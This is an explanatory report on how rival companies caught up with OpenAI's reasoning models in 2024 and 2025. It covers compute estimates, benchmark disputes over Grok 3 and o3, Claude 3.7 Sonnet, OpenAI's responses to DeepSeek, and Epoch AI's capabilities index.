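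In May 2025, Nvidia researchers argued in *ProRL* that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, regularly resetting the reference model so that the model being trained could keep changing. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had been weak, such as unfamiliar logic puzzles.

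Nvidia started with the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, which had already learned from R1's traces. The experiment therefore shows that long training can extend what a reasoning model can do, but not that a raw base model would have improved in the same way. R1-Zero trained for about five times as many steps as Nvidia's model, so the findings from short academic runs may not apply to R1-Zero.

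### How much pretraining was reasoning worth?

Epoch AI estimated the value of reasoning training by calculating how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the test scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute, found the amount of compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. By this estimate, a GPT model without reasoning training would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond.

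Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, and for the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. The estimates for Claude ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 100, and Epoch AI's central estimate for early reasoning models was about 10. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and concluded that the training and the longer answers contributed about equally, which would make each worth roughly a factor of three.

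Epoch AI called these estimates highly uncertain. It had few models to fit a curve to and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The result also depends on how long the model thinks. Claude's extended thinking, for example, produced 10 to 20 times as much output. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined, and reasoning models had little advantage at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken.

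A tenfold gain for probably less than 20% more training compute would have let a follower make up for a lot of missing pretraining, at least in mathematics and science. But a company with a stronger base model could apply the same training and stay ahead, as xAI later tried to do with Grok 3, which had a much larger pretraining run. Epoch AI had too few data points to calculate the gain for DeepSeek or Qwen, but DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model suggests that the gain would have differed between base models.

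A strong base model also can't explain why companies that already had one waited. Google, Anthropic and Meta all had capable models in 2024, and Second Thoughts asked why none of them had built a reasoning model sooner if it was so cheap. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher quoted there, answered that OpenAI's proof of concept "did most of the heavy lifting" because it led other companies to form teams to copy the result. Google fits this explanation, since it had the base models and experience with reinforcement learning but began work on longer thinking only around when o1-preview was released.

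## How did xAI and Anthropic catch up, and how much did computing power help?

The next company to release a reasoning model was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which launched Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 after an enormous pretraining run. Anthropic followed a week later with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably took about a tenth as much computing power. Anthropic had focused it more on everyday programming than on competition mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 also took about a hundred times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1, so comparing the three models gives a rough test of how much compute mattered.

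### Colossus

xAI was only about 19 months old, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*. Its great advantage was Colossus, a data centre full of Nvidia H100 chips. Teslarati reports that xAI got the first 100,000 chips running in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92.

Accounts differ on how many of these chips trained Grok 3. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, mentions 200,000, while Neowin's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok 3 reasoning model* gives "over 100,000" chips and 200 million chip-hours. After pretraining had ended, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* still described the expansion to 200,000 as yet to come, so the lower number is more likely for most of the run. At 100,000 chips, 200 million chip-hours would take about 83 days of continuous work, ending in early January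 2025. That total is about 72 times the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3.

xAI's launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), claims "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models". A commenter on *Go Grok Yourself*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, called this highly misleading because the tenfold figure in the launch video was a comparison with Grok 2, xAI's earlier model. The commenter thought Grok 3 had used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used about 12 times as much compute as Grok 2 and, more speculatively, 13 times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The claim may therefore be true of some rivals' models but not others.

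### Grok 3's reasoning modes

Users switched on Grok 3's reasoning with a button marked Think, and the model then worked for a few seconds to several minutes. News reports also described a Big Brain mode, which used even more computing power and which xAI recommended for mathematics, science and coding, but xAI's launch post covers only Think. At first, only subscribers to the top plan of X, Musk's social network, could use Think. The plan cost $40 a month in the United States.

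xAI disclosed little about how it had trained the model to reason. It described reinforcement learning "at an unprecedented scale" but gave no figures. It said this had taught Grok 3 to backtrack from errors, simplify steps and draw on knowledge from pretraining, which is roughly what OpenAI had said about o1. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, the training problems were mainly in mathematics and coding, and xAI kept back the model's size, its data and its training methods.

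In February 2025, training could be "unprecedented" in scale without using much computing power. DeepSeek had used 147,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero and R1, which xAI's Colossus cluster could in principle have supplied in less than two hours.

xAI had about six weeks between the end of pretraining and the launch. DeepSeek and Moonshot published their recipes during that time, so xAI could have borrowed from them, although it has not said whether it did. It may also have tried out its methods on smaller models while the large one was still in pretraining. Either way, the work was rushed. xAI described both Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini as still in training when it released them.

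It's unclear how much of Grok 3's reasoning users could see. xAI wrote that the mind of Grok 3 (Think) was "completely open", and one user quoted by Mowshowitz was pleased that the traces were public and similar to DeepSeek's. But *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that the models showed some reasoning tokens and obscured others to make distillation harder. Developers got access to Grok 3 mini in April and could read its raw traces, according to Box, a company that offers the model to its customers.

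### The dispute over xAI's charts

xAI's headline result was 93.3% on AIME 2025, an exam so new that it was unlikely to be in the training data. The launch post labels this as a consensus score (cons@64). In xAI's chart, however, it stood beside 86.6% for o3-mini, the small reasoning model that OpenAI had released at the end of January, and that score was for single attempts. An OpenAI employee objected on X.

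xAI had also published its own single-attempt scores, so the comparison is easy to redo. The figures come from Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*:

| Model | AIME 2025, single attempt | AIME 2025, cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.6% | not shown |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |

On single attempts the order reverses, with o3-mini leading Grok 3 by about nine points, or between one and two questions on a fifteen-question exam. The chart had no consensus score for o3-mini. If voting had helped o3-mini as much as it helped Grok 3 mini, o3-mini would have reached about 95%, ahead of both xAI models.

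Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the accusation "Completely Wrong" and told OpenAI's staff, "We just used the same method you guys used", according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 benchmarks misleading*. He shared an earlier AIME chart in support. OpenAI had indeed mixed the two kinds of score, but in a way that favored its older model, o1, while xAI's chart favored its new one. Data Phoenix explains that OpenAI gave o1 the benefit of voting to show that o3-mini could beat it with a single attempt.

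Some people in the discussion argued that even single-attempt scores are not comparable unless the models use similar amounts of computing power. Lambert complained that, at the launch, xAI had not explained the shaded parts of its bars or what each result had cost to produce. He also noted that xAI had shown results from only four tests of its language model, while DeepSeek and Google had launched theirs with 10 to 20.

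The same mismatch appears in other people's accounts. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 beat o3-mini by 85% to 80% on the science test GPQA, but the 85% is Grok 3's score with many samples. According to Towards AI, Grok 3 scored 80.2% and o3-mini 79.7% with one attempt each, a difference of one question in 200.

Grok 3 still did well in some tests. According to the same DeepLearning.AI article, Grok 3 mini, in its usual mode, beat o3-mini on the 2024 AIME, on GPQA and on recent programming problems. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access, spent about two hours with Grok 3 and placed it near o1-pro, the version of o1 in OpenAI's $200 subscription, and slightly above DeepSeek-R1. Given a paper about GPT-2, Grok 3 with Think worked out how much computation OpenAI had needed to train that model, which the paper doesn't state directly, while o1-pro failed. But Grok 3 could not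 decode a message hidden in an emoji, a task on which R1 had once made some progress. Other early users quoted by Mowshowitz found Grok 3 less useful than R1 or o1-pro for most of what they did.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

OpenAI sold o1 and GPT-4o as separate models. Anthropic argued in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that people use one brain for both quick answers and deep thought, and that a model should work the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer at once or switch to "extended thinking", and Anthropic called it the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. Grok 3 users already had a button that did much the same thing, but xAI presented Grok 3 (Think) as a separate reasoning model.

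Developers had finer control and could set a thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens the model could use for reasoning, of up to 128,000. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and counted thinking as output, so a budget of 16,000 tokens cost at most 24 cents and the full budget at most $1.92. Developers could therefore set a large budget for a hard bug and no budget for a simple question. Anthropic kept the same price per token as for the previous Sonnet and made extended thinking available on every plan except the free one.

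Anthropic also let users read the model's thinking, as DeepSeek had and OpenAI had not. Willison wrote in his blog post *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that Mistral's models and Meta's Llama were the only big model families still without a reasoning model.

Anthropic said it had optimised "somewhat less" for competition problems in mathematics and computer science and had shifted towards the tasks businesses actually use language models for. Kate Jensen, its head of revenue, likewise spoke to Amazon about "real-world, practical tasks". The shift made commercial sense because programmers were among Claude's main users, and it suited reinforcement learning because tests can check a program automatically. Anthropic released a programming tool, Claude Code, on the same day. It said that in early testing the tool finished some tasks in one pass that would normally take a person at least 45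 minutes.

The scores reflect that choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed o1, o3-mini, R1 and Grok 3 on AIME 2024, according to Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race*. But it did very well on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing bugs in real software, even without extended thinking, and Anthropic claimed the best result to date. Anthropic also published praise from several programming companies, all customers it had picked itself.

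GPQA shows most clearly how much the thinking added:

| GPQA Diamond | Without extended reasoning | With reasoning, single attempt | With reasoning, many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.0% | 78.2% | 84.8% |
| Grok 3 | 75.4% | 80.2% | 84.6% |
| o3-mini | – | 79.7% | – |
| o1 (December) | – | 75.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 71.5% | – |

Extended thinking added ten points to Claude's score and five to Grok's. Grok 3 was seven points ahead when both models answered immediately, but only two when both reasoned. The last column is a poor comparison because Anthropic used 256 samples per question, according to BestHub's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, while xAI used 64.

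### A hundred times the compute

Epoch AI measures training compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The table lists Epoch's compute estimates alongside the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released ten days after Grok 3, is a very large model without reasoning training.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | ECI | 90% interval |
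|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 130.8 | 125.8–131.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.8 | 139.7–143.1 |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139.1 | 136.4–140.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| Grok 3 mini | no estimate | 141.0 | 138.5–142.8 |

Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It used a hundred times as much compute as R1 but scored slightly lower, and the uncertainty intervals for the two scores almost coincide. The extra compute may still have helped xAI.

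But Epoch AI's score for Grok 3 probably leaves out the reasoning mode. Epoch AI lists the version that xAI opened to developers in April 2025 and doesn't mention thinking, whereas its entries for Grok 3 mini specify low or high reasoning effort, and several of those for Claude give a thinking budget. Box also describes Grok 3 mini as the model that "thinks before responding". Epoch AI doesn't explicitly state which mode it tested, but the score is close to that of GPT-4.5, which had similar training compute and no reasoning mode.

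If so, the comparison is between a reasoning model and a much larger model that answers immediately, and it mostly shows how much reasoning training helped. DeepSeek gained 6.6 points on the index between V3 and R1 with about 6% more training compute. xAI gained 8.3 points between Grok 2 and Grok 3 with about 12 times the training compute. Outsiders had overestimated what DeepSeek spent. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate of around $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning, more than three times the $294,000 total DeepSeek later published.

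These figures still don't show that reasoning training is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute. DeepSeek was also better at pretraining, at least compared with xAI's earlier work, since V3 scores higher than Grok 2 with a ninth of the compute. R1 uses far more compute on each answer than a model that responds at once, and training totals leave that out. And between Grok 2 and Grok 3, xAI surely changed more than the amount of compute.

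Grok 3 mini's score suggests that the full model would have scored above 139.1 with its reasoning switched on. Mini is the smaller model, judging by its name, but it scored about two points higher, and Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* confirms that it was run with high reasoning effort. However, the two models' intervals overlap, and mini had also beaten the full model on AIME 2025 when both were reasoning. A commenter in the forum thread *Who has written up forecasts on how reasoning will scale?* offers a possible reason. Long reasoning is slower and more expensive on a large model, so default settings tend to give small models more tokens to think with. Without a compute estimate for mini, its score can't show how much xAI could have saved.

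Comparing Grok 3 and R1 when both are reasoning is a fairer test of the extra compute. On the 2025 AIME, Grok 3 scored 77.3% with a single attempt and R1 scored about 75%. On GPQA, Grok 3 led by almost nine points. The gap was wider between their non-reasoning versions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where Grok 3 scored 43.6% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 24.9%. Each company ran its own tests, so small gaps mean little, but the pattern makes sense because a bigger pretraining run gives a model more knowledge, which matters more in science and factual recall than in competition mathematics.

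Grok 3 in its standard mode also nearly equalled o1 on GPQA, scoring 75.4% against 75.7%. A large enough pretraining run can apparently match long reasoning on some tests, though at far greater expense. However, xAI could have trained standard Grok 3 partly on a reasoning model's outputs, as DeepSeek did with its V3 chatbot, so the size of the pretraining run may not fully explain the score.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is further evidence that a follower didn't need xAI's resources. Epoch AI estimates that training it took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, based on comments from Anthropic that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Even the top of that range is less than a third of the estimate for Grok 3. Claude's higher ECI score is harder to interpret, because Epoch AI gives the same score to all versions of a model, with and without extended thinking.

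Computing power probably helped xAI most by making up for its lack of experience. Lambert thought scale was the simplest explanation for Grok 3, and judged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still trained models more efficiently than xAI. Mowshowitz also credited xAI with executing well at large scale but doubted that it was doing much else special. A company that started later than its rivals could thus nearly catch up by buying computing power, though its model was probably more expensive to run.

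The size of one training run is also a poor measure of a company's computing power, since the company needs chips for failed experiments and for serving customers too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that by the end of 2025 xAI was using the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s, compared with 1.2 million for Anthropic and 1.7 million for OpenAI. To get more, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of Colossus, as Willison reported. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and by then the owner of xAI, disclosed in a stock-market filing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, although either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

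## How did OpenAI respond to its rivals?

Between December 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI released the full o1, previewed its successor, o3, and gave free users their first reasoning model. Several of these moves came within days of a rival's release, but OpenAI had already planned most of them. The clearest signs of a reaction came after DeepSeek released R1 in January, when OpenAI changed how much of its models' reasoning it showed and probably also changed its prices.

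### The full o1 and the $200 plan

OpenAI already planned to release the full o1 before any rival had announced a reasoning model. On 31 October 2024, its leaders told Reddit users that the full model was coming soon and was noticeably better than o1-preview, according to a summary on the company's forum, *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024). OpenAI released it on 5 December.

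The full o1 model could reason about images as well as text. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model* (2024) reported a 34% reduction in the model's error rate. Plus and Team subscribers got access immediately, and business and university customers got it a week later.

The new Pro plan included unlimited use of o1 and access to the more powerful o1-pro. At $200 a month, it cost ten times as much as Plus (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Pro plan with reasoning-optimized o1 pro mode LLM*, 2024). OpenAI justified the plan by saying that its best models needed more and more computing power, and it said nothing to connect the plan to rivals. DeepSeek was letting people use its reasoning model for free at the time, so OpenAI was clearly not trying to compete on price.

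The launch opened a series of daily announcements that OpenAI had advertised the day before. OpenAI's *12 Days* lists o1's release to developers on the ninth day, 17 December. Developers could now have o1 call other software and return answers in a fixed format, and OpenAI reported that it did both much better than GPT-4o. On TAU-bench, which tests a model as a customer-service agent, o1 completed 73.5% of the shop tasks and 54.2% of the airline tasks. This release also looks like part of the rollout OpenAI had begun in September, and there is no evidence that a rival influenced its date.

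### The o3 preview

OpenAI ended the series on 20 December by presenting o3 and a smaller model, o3-mini. It skipped the name o2 because a phone company already used it. OpenAI had already arranged for ARC Prize, the non-profit behind a well-known reasoning test, to run o3 on 500 puzzles and present the results at the event. o3 therefore can't have been a hurried reply to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which Google had released the day before the event.

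OpenAI's reason for showing a model that the public couldn't yet use is less clear. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said they "thought it would be fun" to go from one frontier model to the next, according to *o3 oh my*. The November models from DeepSeek and Alibaba may have given OpenAI another reason, but nobody at the company said so.

Willison (2024) recorded the scores in *Live blog* as OpenAI showed them. o3 had a Codeforces rating of 2,727, compared with 1,891 for o1. It scored 96.7% on AIME 2024 and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, while o1 scored 83.3% and 78.0%. The o1 figures match the consensus scores OpenAI had published in September, so o3's may not be from single attempts either.

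#### ARC-AGI

The most striking result was on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. GPT-4o had scored 5%, and o1 had scored 32% at its highest setting.

At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 at two levels of computing power. The table shows the results for 100 unpublished puzzles from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with the cost of each puzzle at three different prices:

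| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost at $60 per million tokens (o1) | $20 | $3,420 |
| Cost at $600 (o1-pro) | $201 | $34,200 |
| Cost at $80 (o3-pro) | $27 | $4,560 |

The cost estimates vary so much because o3 had no price in December 2024. ARC Prize first based its estimate on o1's price, and *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) quotes the result, $6,677 for 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price in March 2025 and to o3-pro's in December 2025. None of these figures shows what OpenAI spent. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

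ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough, but OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Other programs were also close to solving the old test. A large group of entries from ARC Prize's own contest, each using little computing power, could together score 81% on another private set.

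#### FrontierMath

OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. A month later, Fortune (2025) described the result as part of "a bit of a benchmarking scandal", because OpenAI had funded the test.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the solutions to all but 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the test's launch in November but received only ahead of the o3 announcement. As a result, many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Having the solutions doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders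 could not check whether it had.

#### What changed by April

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December version, was tuned for chat and products, and had less computing power for each answer. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI.

OpenAI's o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be easier. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version published in March, o3 scored below 3% at both low and medium effort. Such tests have not stayed difficult for long. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026, OpenAI's Astra had scored 99.9% on the third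 version in ARC Prize's assessment.

Epoch AI tested the released o3 and published its results on 18 April, putting the model at about 10% on FrontierMath (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched this one, though the company had promoted the higher one (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*). Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems. It had tested o3 on 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180.

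Supporting software can make that much difference. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort solved 9.2% of FrontierMath problems in one attempt, and over 32% when it could run Python programs. The December scores therefore showed what OpenAI could achieve with a special model and a very large budget, a combination its customers never got.

### The week after R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Its app became the top free app in Apple's App Store the following weekend, and technology shares fell sharply on Monday 27 January. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost about 17% of its value. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* explains that the chatbot's popularity seemed to undermine the assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power. DeepSeek had not yet published R1's training cost, so the best-known official figure was V3's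 $5.6 million.

That night Altman called R1 "an impressive model, particularly around what they’re able to deliver for the price", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. He said OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models" and "pull up some releases". He was explicitly promising to respond to DeepSeek, but he didn't name the releases, and it is hard to find one that clearly came early.

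#### o3-mini

OpenAI had already planned to release o3-mini, the most obvious candidate for a response to R1, before R1 came out. Altman said on 20 December that o3-mini would come around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1, he said it would ship in "a couple of weeks", according to Boorghani's *OpenAI launches new o3-mini reasoning model with a free ChatGPT version*. OpenAI released it on schedule. AI News' *o3-mini is all you need* (2025) also says the release was planned before R1.

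OpenAI's o3-mini was the first reasoning model that people without a subscription could use in ChatGPT. Plus and Team subscribers got 150 messages a day, up from 50 with o1-mini. OpenAI (2025) said that o3-mini at medium reasoning effort matched o1 in mathematics, programming and science, but that o1 had broader general knowledge. Outside testers preferred o3-mini's answers to o1-mini's 56% of the time and found 39% fewer major errors in them on difficult questions.

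The price is better evidence of a reaction. DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning in High Gear* gives the OpenAI prices in this table, and the last row is what DeepSeek charged on its own service:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| o1-mini | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |

o3-mini was 63% cheaper than o1-mini and cost less than a tenth as much as o1, but still twice as much as R1. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini* argued that o3-mini was at least competitive with DeepSeek once caching and hosting costs were included.

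AI News considered o3-mini's price cut part of OpenAI's response to R1. That is likely but unproven. In its cost comparison at the o3 event in December, OpenAI used o1-mini's cost as an estimate for o3-mini's, so it may not yet have decided on the much lower price. But OpenAI had been cutting prices for years, and its announcement presented this cut as part of that trend.

In Stratechery's March 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said DeepSeek had made him "really think differently about what we put in the free tier". However, he was explaining why free users would get GPT-5, and did not say when OpenAI had decided to give them o3-mini.

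#### Deep research

On Sunday 2 February OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web at length and writes a report. It ran on a version of o3, which gave subscribers some access to the model more than two months before its general release. The launch may have been one of those Altman had promised to bring forward, or a response to Google, which already had a research tool with the same name. No statement from OpenAI supports either explanation, and such a product would have taken longer than a week to build.

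### Showing more of the reasoning

OpenAI reacted most clearly by changing how it displayed reasoning. On 31 January, the day o3-mini came out, Altman and several colleagues answered questions on Reddit again. They said OpenAI would soon show "a much more helpful and detailed" version of the model's thinking, and Altman credited R1 with changing his mind. *o3-mini Early Days*, a review by Mowshowitz, reports that they cited distillation by competitors as the reason for not showing everything.

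OpenAI made the change in early February. It told TechRadar, in *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, that the model first thinks freely, then takes an extra step to review its raw chain of thought, remove unsafe content and simplify difficult ideas. This step can also translate the result for people who don't use English. OpenAI said users had told it that following the reasoning helped them make decisions and trust the answers.

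Users still saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and some immediately complained. Others accused OpenAI of copying DeepSeek. TechRadar's reviewer, who had criticised o3-mini for showing too little, thought the new version was a big step forward.

Altman spoke more directly in the March interview. He said OpenAI had good reasons for hiding the chain of thought, but that doing so had left room for someone else to have "a viral moment", and he called the episode "a good wake-up call". He played down the model's ability as a cause of DeepSeek's success with the public, which he attributed mainly to giving free users a frontier model and showing its reasoning, which people found "sort of transfixing". Altman has an interest in that explanation as an OpenAI executive, but it fits the two changes his company made.

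### Merging the model lines

On 12 February Altman announced that OpenAI would combine its GPT and reasoning models. In a statement reproduced by Willison, he said GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without a chain of thought. GPT-5 would then set its own reasoning time, and OpenAI would no longer release o3 separately.

This plan was older than any rival's reasoning model. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said at the Reddit session in October 2024 that he expected the two lines to converge, according to Indie Hackers' *OpenAI previews an exciting future during Reddit AMA*. Anthropic released its hybrid model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12 days after Altman's announcement.

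Altman's own explanation was that the list of models in ChatGPT had become too complicated. Figures he published in August 2025 support him, as they suggest that most customers had not been switching to reasoning models. After GPT-5 launched, the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus users.

On 4 April Altman reversed part of the plan, announcing that OpenAI would release o3 and o4-mini "after all" and GPT-5 a few months later. His post mentioned no competitor, though he may have been reacting to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released ten days earlier. OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, o3, came out later than planned. In December Altman had promised it shortly after o3-mini, but it took two and a half months, despite his January promise to speed things up.

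### Open models

At the January Reddit session, someone asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights (the trained parameters) and publishing research. Altman replied that the company was discussing it and said, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported that he added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the highest priority. In the same session, he called R1 "a very good model" and predicted that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years".

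Weil was more cautious, saying that OpenAI had released older models before and was considering releasing more. Mowshowitz thought Weil's answer was fine and Altman's "catastrophically bad". He thought OpenAI could never open its leading models, because that would be dangerous and would destroy its business, so Altman had conceded a principle he had no intention of following.

By March, OpenAI had warned the US government about companies building on DeepSeek's freely available models. The Stratechery interviewer asked Altman whether the solution was to make OpenAI's models freely available too. "Yeah, I think we should do that," Altman answered, but he did not announce a launch.

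OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI used the Apache 2.0 licence, as Alibaba had for QwQ, and let users read the full chain of thought. Its strongest models stayed closed, so the release was closer to Weil's answer than to what Altman had seemed to promise.

DeepSeek probably made the release more urgent, since Altman discussed open models in response to questions about DeepSeek. But he had wanted to release an open model for years. In October 2022, he told OpenAI's board that he would like to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, according to an email that emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against him. He wanted to do it "before Stability or someone else does", referring to the start-up Stability AI. He thought it would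 discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money.

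## How long did OpenAI's lead last?

OpenAI's lead in reasoning models lasted between about ten weeks and more than eleven months, depending on which version of o1 a rival had to match, which rivals count, and which test is used. DeepSeek's preview model beat o1-preview at competition mathematics 69 days after o1-preview's release. On one set of unusual programming tasks, no open-weight model had matched o1 even eleven months after that release.

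### Counting from release to release

The simplest measure is the number of days between OpenAI's release and each rival's:

| Rival model | Release | Days after o1-preview | Days after the full o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 15 days before |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 46 |
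| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 | 74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 194 | 110 |

The last column counts from 5 December, when ChatGPT subscribers got the full o1. Developers got it on 17 December, only 34 days before R1 came out.

OpenAI's lead can reasonably be measured from either date. Rivals could read o1's scores and study its training chart in September, so DeepSeek had 130 days to respond before it released R1. But OpenAI had been selling the full o1 for less than seven weeks when R1, which had similar mathematics scores, went online for anyone to download. The shorter period probably mattered more for OpenAI's business.

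Release dates don't measure quality, though. Google's December model was much more limited than o1, and each company chose which of its own scores to publish, so a fairer comparison would rate the models on a common scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. Its method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the method can likewise compare models never tested on the same benchmarks.

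*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50% on it, one at 145 should score 73%, and one at 135 should score 27%. Epoch AI uses a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results at once. A benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it, not because someone decided it was hard.

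The index's units are arbitrary, and it has no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It noted that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete about half the time.

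Because the ECI is a single number, a specialised model can be excellent in its own field and still get a low score. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* cites evidence that benchmark scores reflect more than one kind of ability, and fits a version of the index with four. This matters for the early reasoning models because their strengths were very uneven.

### Where o1 and its rivals stood

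These are Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release date in Epoch AI's data | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
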